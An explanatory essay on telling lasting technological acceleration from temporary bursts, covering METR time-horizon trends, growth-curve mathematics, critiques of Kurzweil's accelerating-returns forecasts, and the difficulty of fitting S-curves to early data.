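# Telling lasting technological acceleration from a temporary burst

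## How growth can speed up, hold steady or stop

Technological acceleration is an increase in how fast a technology improves. Some speed-ups have lasted for decades and others have faded within a few years, and observers often disagree about which kind is under way. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, argues that exponential change goes unnoticed for a long time and then becomes visible and explosive. His critics reply that an S-curve, which climbs steeply and later levels off, looks the same early on. The dispute is older than today's AI systems, but AI is now a closely watched case.

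That case rests on a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, defines it as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the system takes. AI systems typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself*.

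A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows 8-fold. Whether to plan for the larger figure depends on whether the faster growth is lasting or temporary.

### Four patterns behind one speed-up

Suppose a measure doubled every seven months for years, then doubled twice in the last eight months, and is now 100. At least four patterns fit that record.

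The apparent acceleration may have been a *one-time jump*, a sudden gain after which growth returns to its old rate. When measurements are few, a jump can look like faster growth. Over eight months, the old trend would have multiplied the measure by 2.2. A single extra gain of about 80%, say from one good idea that every developer adopted at once, would raise that to a factor of 4, the same increase as two four-month doublings.

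A *temporary burst* is a longer stretch of faster growth, after which the rate falls back to its old value or below. With a *faster steady rate*, the doubling time settles at four months. In a *continuing acceleration*, the growth rate keeps rising, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The numbers below are invented. The last row assumes that the pace rises from three doublings a year today to four after one year and five after two.

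| Pattern | Doubling time from today | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 7 months | 181 | 328 | 594 | 1,077 |
| Temporary burst | 4 months for one more year, then 7 | 283 | 800 | 1,449 | 2,625 |
| Faster steady rate | 4 months | 283 | 800 | 2,263 | 6,400 |
| Continuing acceleration | 4 months, falling to 3 and then 2.4 | 308 | 1,131 | 4,935 | 25,600 |

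Six months of good measurements would be enough to identify the one-time jump, but would do little to tell the other patterns apart. The burst and the faster steady rate are defined to be identical for the first year, and continuing acceleration is only 9% ahead of them at six months. Real measurements are much less precise than that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 320 minutes with an uncertainty range from 170 to 729. After two years, though, the highest row is 24 times the lowest.

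A burst can matter even if it fades, because it leaves the measure at a higher level. In the table, the burst ends 2.4 times higher than the jump. Even if its growth then slowed to one doubling in fourteen months, the measure would stand at 1,449 after two years, and the path of the jump would need another six months to catch up.

Average doubling times over past periods do not show whether growth is still speeding up or sped up only once. METR reports about 196 days for the series from 2019 on, 131 days from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on. Continuing acceleration could produce this sequence, but so could a single break in 2024, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years.

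### Three growth curves

Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every unit of time:

X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here X₀ is the starting level and D is the doubling time. The same law can be written as X′ = gX, where X′ is the increase per unit of time and g is a constant growth rate, so X grows faster in proportion to its size. On an ordinary plot, where equal steps up the vertical axis represent equal amounts, the curve starts shallow and gets steadily steeper. On a logarithmic plot, where equal steps represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100), it is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

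Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−rK(t − m)))

The constant r sets the speed, and m is the date of the inflection point, when absolute gains stop rising and begin to fall. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, gives a form that is easier to follow, for knowledge X with an upper limit K: X′ = r(K − X)X. While X is small, K − X is almost equal to K, and growth is almost exponential. As X rises, the percentage growth rate, r(K − X), falls. It is 90% of its original value when X is a tenth of the limit, 50% at half the limit and 10% at nine tenths. On an ordinary plot, X follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at half the limit. On a logarithmic plot, the curve looks almost straight at first and then gradually flattens.

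A single logistic curve never bends upward on a logarithmic plot. Its doubling time can only lengthen, so it cannot explain a drop from seven months to four. If an S-curve lies behind the speed-up, it must be a new one on top of older growth. For example, a new method might gradually multiply performance by ten and then yield no further gains. The logarithmic plot would then show the old slope, a steeper stretch, and the old slope again at a level ten times higher. The steep stretch is a one-time jump if it is short and a temporary burst if it lasts years.

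In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level reached:

X(t) = C / (T − t)

Hyperbolic growth follows the formula x = C/(T − t), where t is time, C is a constant and T is the date at which x goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until T. With sixteen years left, the next doubling takes eight years, followed by doublings of four, two and one. On an ordinary plot, the curve resembles an exponential with a longer flat stretch and a steeper rise. A logarithmic plot distinguishes the two, at least with clean data, because an exponential is a straight line there, while a hyperbola keeps bending upward and becomes vertical at T.

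The formula X′ = gX^φ in Sandberg's review covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth. The exponent φ expresses how strongly the current level of X affects its further growth. Growth is exponential when φ = 1 and slower than exponential when φ is below 1. When φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date (φ = 2 gives the hyperbola above). No real quantity reaches infinity. Sandberg treats the infinite value as a sign that the model stops applying near that date and that factors it omits take over, which is no reason to reject its fit to earlier years.

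Growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite at a finite date. The last row of the table follows 100 · 2^(3t + t²/2), with t in years, which bends upward on a logarithmic plot but stays finite on every date. The same is true of what Kurzweil calls a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. A small change in the growth law can make the difference. Among the laws in Sandberg's review, X′ = (1 + log X)X accelerates forever without reaching infinity, while X′ = (1 + log²X)X reaches it at a finite date. A few years of noisy data would probably not be enough to tell those two apart.

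Exponential growth that consumes physical resources cannot last forever either. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on that volume must eventually fall below any exponential. The argument is sound, but it doesn't help predict the next two years, because an ultimate limit is compatible with every row of the table.

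### Two meanings of "accelerating"

A quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year grows to 200, 400 and then 800. Its yearly gains rise from 100 to 200 to 400, so it is accelerating in the sense that a car accelerates when its speed rises. But its growth rate stays at 100% a year, so by that measure it is not accelerating.

Exponential growth can be very slow, even though its gains keep rising. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The account grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. In the second post of the series, Felten adds that its owner will not experience a "wealth explosion".

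Much of the argument over acceleration comes from mixing these meanings. One person shows an exponential on an ordinary plot and concludes that progress is speeding up, while another shows the same data as a straight line on a logarithmic plot and concludes that progress is steady. When Felten wrote in his post that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied below it that economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over much longer periods the percentage rate itself has climbed. This is a substantive disagreement about growth rates, and much of it depends on the period chosen.

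The claimed drop in doubling time from seven months to four would mean that the growth rate rose, whereas in a plain exponential it stays constant. But two successive doubling times can establish at most one increase in the rate, which may then stay at the faster level or fall back. Showing that it keeps rising would require at least a third period with a shorter doubling time than the second. Anthropic writes that the rate of improvement "is accelerating", and elsewhere in the same piece allows that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, though it thinks this unlikely.

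News reports also use "acceleration" to mean a higher rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. This faster pace may or may not be increasing.

### Why the answer depends on the unit

Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the available game points. Felten found that the best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for more than thirty years, a linear trend. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to readers who thought this trend understated the progress. Exponentiating every rating gives a new scale, "ExpElo", which predicts exactly the same game results from the ratios between ratings instead of the differences. On this scale,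 the same programs improve exponentially.

On the Elo scale, a gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds of winning, so gaining 50 points a year doubles the odds against a fixed opponent roughly every two and a half years. The same progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds. Any linear measure can be converted to an exponential one in this way, and taking the logarithm of any exponential measure makes it linear again.

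Felten preferred Elo as the natural measure of skill because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the United States federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. One reader objected that a contest can only rank players, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded this was arguably right for chess but held that other tasks have a clear natural unit, such as the share of images a program labels wrongly. He also noted that perfect play sets a limit on both chess scales.

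Units of measurement can also produce a ceiling. Test scores stop at 100%, so progress measured by them must flatten near the top. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) points out that this flattening does not prove that the underlying ability has stopped improving. Sandberg describes how human perception can instead make steady progress look like a surge. If machine ability rises in a straight line, but people hardly notice differences far below the human level and notice them sharply near it, they will see a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

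Two measures of AI progress differ in this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many standard tests, or benchmarks. The estimate assumes that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and that its expected score rises along a logistic curve as its capability exceeds the difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum.

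METR's chart shows the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, whereas Epoch AI plots the ECI directly. A straight line on METR's chart therefore means exponential progress, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, while a straight line on the ECI chart means a constant number of points per year. These two findings are nearly equivalent. In the formula that Kwa and colleagues use, a system's chance of success depends on the logarithm of its horizon minus the logarithm of the task's length, so the logarithm of the horizon has the same role as the capability score in the ECI. According to Epoch AI, about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, doubling every seven months equals about 8.6 points a year, and doubling every four months equals 15. The change of pace appears on both charts as a line that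 becomes steeper.

It is still an open question whether minutes or doublings better measure how capable a system is. The essay on the missing y-axis compares Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes in the figures it uses, and its successor Opus 4.6, with 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would outweigh all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, which seems far more sensible. But the essay does not endorse the logarithmic scale either. It argues that existing measures can rank systems but cannot show how much better one is than another, and it grants that time may be the right unit for capability after all.

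A forecaster who wants to know when AI systems will complete month-long tasks can use METR's time horizon directly, because it is measured in units of time, however "capability" is defined. The unit has to stay the same throughout the argument, because the name of a curve depends on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several candidate curves to the ECI and to the logarithm of METR's horizon. A straight line fitted to the logged horizon means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. The curve labelled "exponential", fitted to the same logged data, means that the horizon's growth rate itself grows exponentially.

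## Kurzweil's case that exponential change becomes visible late

Kurzweil thinks people notice exponential change late because the early doublings add so little. He set out the argument in an essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), and expanded it in a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He uses "the Singularity" to mean a future period, starting around 2045, in which technology changes too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

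### Feedback, successive S-curves and straight-line forecasts

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from feedback, in which people use the tools of one generation to make better tools for the next. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers worked at computers that filled in many details of the next design. He also describes a second feedback, in which people invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He thinks this makes the growth rate itself rise.

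Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each "paradigm", such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve. As it matures, researchers put more money into possible successors, one of which is usually already in limited use. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were selling well in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

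Kurzweil also uses this succession to answer people who say that every exponential runs out of resources, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. He argues that technology instead draws on its own growing stock of methods and on human ingenuity, which he calls "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect it to reach that limit this century.

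The reply shows how growth can outlast an S-curve, but not that the next successor will arrive on time, or at all. Money and demand give researchers a reason to look for a successor, but one may not be physically possible. Kurzweil (2006) accepts a version of this point in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that anyone who extends an exponential trend must check that the paradigms needed to support it are available and will not saturate. That check has to be made separately for each technology, and five successes in computing don't replace it.

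The rest of Kurzweil's argument is psychological. Over a short period an exponential looks like a straight line, so people assume the pace they have just experienced will continue, which he calls the "intuitive linear view". He recalls a Nobel laureate who said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but he expected the rate to double every decade, so he predicted them in twenty-five calendar years.

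### What the equations assume

An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the feedback into mathematics. It uses two quantities: V, the speed of computing per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The simplest version has two equations, where c₁ and c₂ are constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Kurzweil first assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He considers this cautious, because separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. He also assumes that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where W is knowledge and c₁ and c₂ are the constants of proportionality. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂.

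The model's conclusion depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If the easy discoveries come first, each new one will take more computing than the last. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), a retrospective on Kurzweil's book, makes this objection when it says that progress can accelerate indefinitely only if capabilities keep growing faster than difficulties. The exponent φ from Sandberg's formula can express the same objection. Kurzweil's model has φ = 1. With φ = ½, knowledge would eventually grow only with the square of time, so multiplying the time by ten would multiply knowledge by about a hundred, and the percentage growth rate would keep falling.

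To get a growth rate that itself grows, the appendix adds spending on computing, N, and assumes that it rises exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t)]

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises by the same percentage each year as spending does. So the acceleration comes entirely from growth in spending, which the model takes as given. If spending levels off, the growth rate stops rising and W returns to plain exponential growth.

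The result also depends on φ being exactly 1, as it is in Kurzweil's version. If φ is below 1 and spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge settles at c₄/(1 − φ). With spending growing at 10% a year and φ = ½, knowledge ends up growing at 20% a year. With φ = 0.95, the rate would settle at 200%, so growth could speed up for decades before levelling off. If φ is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date.

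Kurzweil's 2001 essay used a different formula, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which he also called a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the combined exponent is proportional to t² and the growth rate rises linearly. This acceleration is much slower than a double exponential's and is the same kind as in the last row of the table of four growth patterns. The 2005 version corrects the mathematics.

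In the appendix, Kurzweil also derives double exponential growth without using spending. He rejects hyperbolic laws such as dW/dt = W² because they lead to infinite knowledge, which he finds hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He proposes dW/dt = W + W ln W instead. The logarithm represents a network effect, in which a network's value to each user grows in proportion to the logarithm of its size. This law produces double exponential growth, but it isn't independent support for the past trends, because he chose the extra term partly to match the double exponential growth he already saw in them.

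The evidence comes from 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by about 2000. His fitted curve for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

S = 10^(6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The growth rate in this formula rises 3.4-fold per century, so it doubles about every 57 years. The curve itself has a doubling time of 1.2 years in 2000. The table compares the curve with what would follow if its doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years from 2000 on, or had gone back to two years.

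| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every 1.2 years from 2000 | Doubling every 2 years from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ (his estimate for a human brain) | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁹ (simulating every neuron in detail) | 2032 | 2038 | 2064 |
| 10²⁶ (all human brains together) | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

Kurzweil's dates depend little on his estimate of the brain's capacity and heavily on whether growth holds up. He often says that critics can raise the estimate by a large factor without moving the date much. He is right, since a thousandfold increase delays the date by nine years on his curve. But a return to the doubling time of the 1950s would delay it by twenty-one years, even at the lower estimate.

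### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

Kurzweil's best-known estimate is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He bases it on the "paradigm-shift rate", meaning how often people change their basic technical approach, which he says doubles every decade.

One way to add up the century is to give each decade the rate it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts as ten years at double speed, or 20 years of progress. The second counts as 40, the third as 80, and the tenth as 10,240. The total is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the sum becomes an integral:

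(10/ln 2) · (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800

Kurzweil's companion figures also match the stepwise sum, which gives 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century and exactly 100 for the first quarter of the twenty-first. The smooth version gives 14 and 67. Both methods make the twenty-first century about a thousand times as productive as the twentieth, so the difference matters little to his argument.

Nearly all of the 20,460 years of progress come from the last few decades of the century, and half come from the 2090s alone. If the rate doubled every decade until 2050 and then stayed constant, the century would bring about 2,000 years of progress. That would still be a huge change, but reaching 20,460 requires ten doublings in a row.

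Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* applies the same growth rate to the past. Doubling every decade means growing about 7% a year. At that rate, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the entire million years before, which the post considers absurd under any reasonable definition of progress. Kurzweil has a partial answer. He holds that the rate of acceleration has itself increased, so the doubling time was longer in the past and the earlier total was larger. But the ten-year doubling time is then recent and has only a short record to support it, yet he applies it to a whole century ahead. He also does not define a unit of progress that would let anyone check either calculation.

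The book also says that the world would make another twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to a book critical of him, argues that this sequence soon becomes absurd if taken literally and continued. Halving the interval each time (14, 7, 3.5 and so on) would fit infinitely many of these twenty-year blocks into 28 years, ending in 2028. Kurzweil's own assumption, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, doesn't lead to an end date. If the doubling is smooth, successive blocks take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total length grows without limit even though each is shorter than the last.

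### Why 1% can be close to the end

Kurzweil's favourite example of exponential change becoming visible late is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read the whole human genome in fifteen years. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, quotes him as saying that the project was only 1% done after seven years and that critics called it impossible. Doubling every year from 1% gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, and reaches 100% after about 6.6 years. Someone who tracked only the finished share would have seen almost no progress for the first seven years, and more than a third of the genome completed in the final year.

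The same arithmetic applies earlier in the project. Kurzweil writes that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome. Completing it from there would take 13.3 doublings, which fits into fifteen years at one doubling a year. All these figures come from Kurzweil, and they vary. In another talk, he says 2% was done after ten years. The figures illustrate the mechanism well but aren't a careful history of the project.

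Kurzweil makes the same point with a story about lily pads that double every few days. The owner of the lake leaves for a holiday when the pads cover less than 1% of it. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake and have killed his fish.

In both examples, growth ends almost as soon as it becomes conspicuous, a point Kurzweil doesn't dwell on. It stops when the lake is covered or the genome is fully sequenced. The fixed total that makes 1% meaningful also limits growth. So the examples support the claim that people notice exponential growth late, but not the further claim that growth then continues.

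Reaching a technical target also doesn't guarantee the benefits people expected from it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* cites New York Times reports, published ten years after the first draft of the human genome, that medicine had seen little of the promised gain. Sequencing was growing exponentially, but the search for treatments did not follow the same curve.

O'Keefe reports that in 2007 Kurzweil thought humanity was near "that 1% moment" in technological growth as a whole. But 1% of the genome is a share of a known total, and nobody knows the total amount of technology, so we can't count how many doublings remain.

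### Whether an exponential has a knee

The book describes a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. Kurzweil writes that the trend becomes explosive soon afterwards. In 2005 he believed information technology was just reaching the knee.

Critics reply that exponentials have no knee. Moving forward by one doubling time doubles every value on the curve, and doubling the range of the vertical axis restores the original picture. The bend's position therefore depends on where the vertical axis ends. Kurzweil marks a knee on a chart whose vertical axis stops at 160. If the axis went up to 1,600, the apparent knee would move 3.3 doubling times to the right. The same objection applies to his double exponential. Its logarithm is a plain exponential, so even on a logarithmic plot the bend moves when the scale changes.

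The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the singularity is a mirage that moves along with the observer. On an ordinary plot, the most recent part of an exponential always looks nearly vertical. If the plot is extended by ten years, that part becomes a gentle slope and the newest years look steep instead. A person who drew the chart in 1800 would have had the same impression that an explosion was imminent.

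In his 2006 response, Kurzweil concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he argues that the levels it passes don't all matter equally to people. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. The internet later grew from 10 million to 80 million, three doublings that look the same on a logarithmic plot as the earlier three, and this growth changed the lives of people everywhere.

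This defence works, but it redefines the knee as the point where the curve crosses a level that people care about, rather than a feature of the curve itself. One such level is the number of users that makes a network worth joining. Different people care about different levels, so there will be many such points, and finding one requires knowing how the technology is used as well as how fast it is growing.

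The defence also weakens Kurzweil's argument, because crossing a threshold explains why a long-running trend suddenly gets attention but not whether the doublings will continue. An S-curve crosses thresholds too, so a technology that has just become useful to everyone may have many doublings left or almost none. Sudden attention is also poor evidence of acceleration, since the internet became conspicuous while doubling every year, as it had before. All that remains of his case is a sound warning against dismissing a measured trend because its present level looks trivial. That warning would have helped forecasters who assumed that genome letters would be sequenced at a constant rate.

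### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots major events in biology and technology, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

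Part of this pattern is built into the chart. Recent events can only have short gaps, because if an event happened a hundred years ago and the next one is also in the past, the gap between them must be less than a hundred years. The choice of events can produce the rest. If a compiler picks about the same number of milestones from each tenfold stretch of time, such as a few from the last hundred years and a few from the last thousand, the gaps will shrink in proportion to age and the points will form a straight line, whatever the true pace of change. Kurzweil's list has one entry for the whole class of mammals but at least five for the centuries since printing.

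Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to suit his argument. His book combines fifteen lists by different authors, with sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the same line appears. The physicist Theodore Modis then grouped the events into 28 "canonical milestones" with a similar result. Combining the lists cancels out the compilers' individual biases, but not the ones they share. All of them lived recently, knew more about recent centuries and cared more about them.

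The straight line also implies that growth becomes infinite on the date the chart is drawn, whatever that date is, because a gap proportional to the time left before the present describes hyperbolic growth. Kelly reproduces an extension by the journalist Kevin Drum, who continued the line up to the present and found that it put the singularity there. Kurzweil calls the extension "utterly invalid", because a line can be projected forward only when time runs along a linear scale. He adds that the charts were meant to show only that acceleration had taken place. That restriction is fair, and it means the milestone charts can't help to date a singularity or predict how long acceleration will last.

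Tools almost certainly changed more slowly fifty thousand years ago than they do now, but it is harder to tell from lists of this kind how much faster the pace has become. A useful check would be whether events in lists compiled in 1800 or 1900 also cluster near the date of compilation. If they do, the clustering comes from how the compilers chose events. Measured series such as population or output avoid this problem because nobody has to decide which events count.

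### How his dated forecasts have fared

Some of Kurzweil's predictions were roughly correct. O'Keefe reports that in the 1980s Kurzweil predicted a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and one did in 1997. He also predicted a worldwide computer network after noticing that the Arpanet was doubling every year. In both cases he had a series of measurements and a definite target.

His medical forecasts did much worse. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, Kurzweil predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. No rich country came near that. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had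 already produced the effect in mice by blocking a gene. The drugs did not arrive in that time. In both cases he assumed that biology would advance at the speed of information technology.

The forecast of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 by 2023 is harder to score, because it depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the leading consumer graphics card that year, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10¹³ standard 32-bit operations per second, or about 1/200 of the forecast performance per dollar. Counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use reduces the shortfall to a factor of a few dozen. Computing kept improving enormously, but more slowly than Kurzweil forecast.

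A handful of cases is too few to estimate a success rate, especially since Kurzweil has made many predictions and some are vague enough to count as either right or wrong. But these cases suggest that his method works well when he extends a measured trend to a known target about a decade ahead, and badly when he applies the same growth rate to a field where nobody has measured it.

His main dates have hardly moved. In the interview he says that his 1980s book predicted machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds two dates in the 2005 book. By 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person by conversation, and the Singularity would follow around 2045. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, the second date comes largely from extrapolating hardware, along with a guess about how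 much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In 2007 Kurzweil told O'Keefe that computers would surpass people by 2027. The publisher's summary of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) lists predictions of AI beyond the human level by the end of the decade, superintelligence during the 2030s and, by 2045, brains connected directly to AI and a millionfold gain in intelligence.

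Kurzweil has not updated some of his supporting numbers when he should have. On *celebrating* (2020), a page marking fifteen years since the book, he reissued the old interview, which predicted 20,000 years of progress "in the 21st century" at today's rate. By his own law, the rate in 2020 should have been four times that of 2000, so the century would contain only about a quarter as many years of progress when measured at the 2020 rate.

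In 2002 Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil $20,000 against his forecast that a computer would show human-level abilities by 2029. Kapor is dismissive of the wider theory and told O'Keefe that Kurzweil is "very good at having a lot of curves that point up to the right". A win for Kurzweil would be a remarkable success for such an early forecast, but it would not settle the dispute over acceleration. The bet is only about whether computers reach a certain level by a certain date, and they could do that through a temporary burst as well as through lasting growth.

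## Why early data rarely reveal where growth will stop

The formula for the logistic curve shows how long an S-curve stays too close to an exponential for anyone to tell them apart.

### How far a logistic curve falls below its exponential

With ceiling K, inflection date m and g for the starting growth rate rK, the logistic formula is

X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters. Dropping the 1 gives the matching exponential, E(t) = K · e^(g(t − m)), which X follows at the start. Dividing X by E gives

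X/E = 1 / (1 + e^(g(t − m))) = 1 − X/K

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by exactly the fraction X/K, the share of the ceiling already reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential.

If a measurement may be off by 20%, a single reading cannot distinguish logistic from exponential growth until the quantity has reached about 20% of its ceiling. That happens two of the initial doubling times before the inflection point, or eight months before it for a quantity that starts out doubling every four months. A forecaster who waits until the gap between the two curves is twice the error gets little more than two months' warning of the inflection point. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider than 20%, with an upper end 2.3 times the central estimate. At the inflection point the exponential curve is twice as high as the logistic curve, so a single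 reading that uncertain would be compatible with both.

More readings help because averaging n readings with independent errors divides the error by √n. The last column shows how many readings, each with a 20% error and all taken near the same level, are needed to reduce the error of their average to the size of the gap.

| Share of ceiling reached (equal to the gap) | Growth still to come | Initial doubling times to the inflection point | Readings needed |
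|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 400 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.2 | 16 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.2 | 4 |
| 20% | 5-fold | 2.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 0 | 1 |

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the forecaster already knows the matching exponential. In practice, the forecaster estimates its level and growth rate from the same readings, and a slightly slower exponential removes much of the gap.

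Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that the readings share. Suppose half the variance of a 20% error comes from a change in counting methods that affects all recent readings alike. The average of sixteen readings is still off by about 15%, and adding more readings can't bring the error below 14%. A shared error that stays constant from the first reading to the last does less harm, because it moves the whole curve up or down without bending it.

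A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact readings determine it, but small errors in those readings can make the calculated ceiling badly wrong. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 passes through about 0.990, 1.961 and 3.846 at intervals of one initial doubling time. The unrounded values give the correct ceiling. If the last value is 1% too low, the calculated ceiling drops to about 49, and if it is 1% too high, the calculation gives no ceiling at all.

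### What happens when people fit the curves

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured these errors by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the size of the errors in the data and the length of the period covered. As a rule of thumb, they found that data covering at least half the S-curve, with each point accurate to better than 10%, give the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, quotes the same rule with 95% confidence. Data that cover half the curve have already reached the inflection point, so the rule doesn't help a forecaster who still needs to predict that point. With less of the curve, the errors grow quickly. For a fit to world population since the time of Christ, Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, reports an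 uncertainty of up to 75% in the ceiling.

Estimates of the ceiling also tend to be too low. By 2007 Modis had been fitting two or three S-curves a day for 22 years, and he warned that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their constraints allow. To compensate, he tries several weightings of the data and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

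Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found the same bias in a simulated epidemic. Until the epidemic reached its real inflection point, the fitted one lay close to the date of the forecast, whenever that was. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. Forecasts of "peak oil" are a practical example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while output went on rising. The predicted dates were wrong even though the data were plentiful and the finite stock of oil made an S-curve a reasonable model. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound in most cases.

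Epidemics allow a closer test, because governments count cases daily and how infection spreads is well understood. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In the model, susceptible people enter lockdown at one rate and leave it at another. A strict enough lockdown makes infections peak and decline, while a slightly weaker one leaves them growing exponentially, but more slowly.

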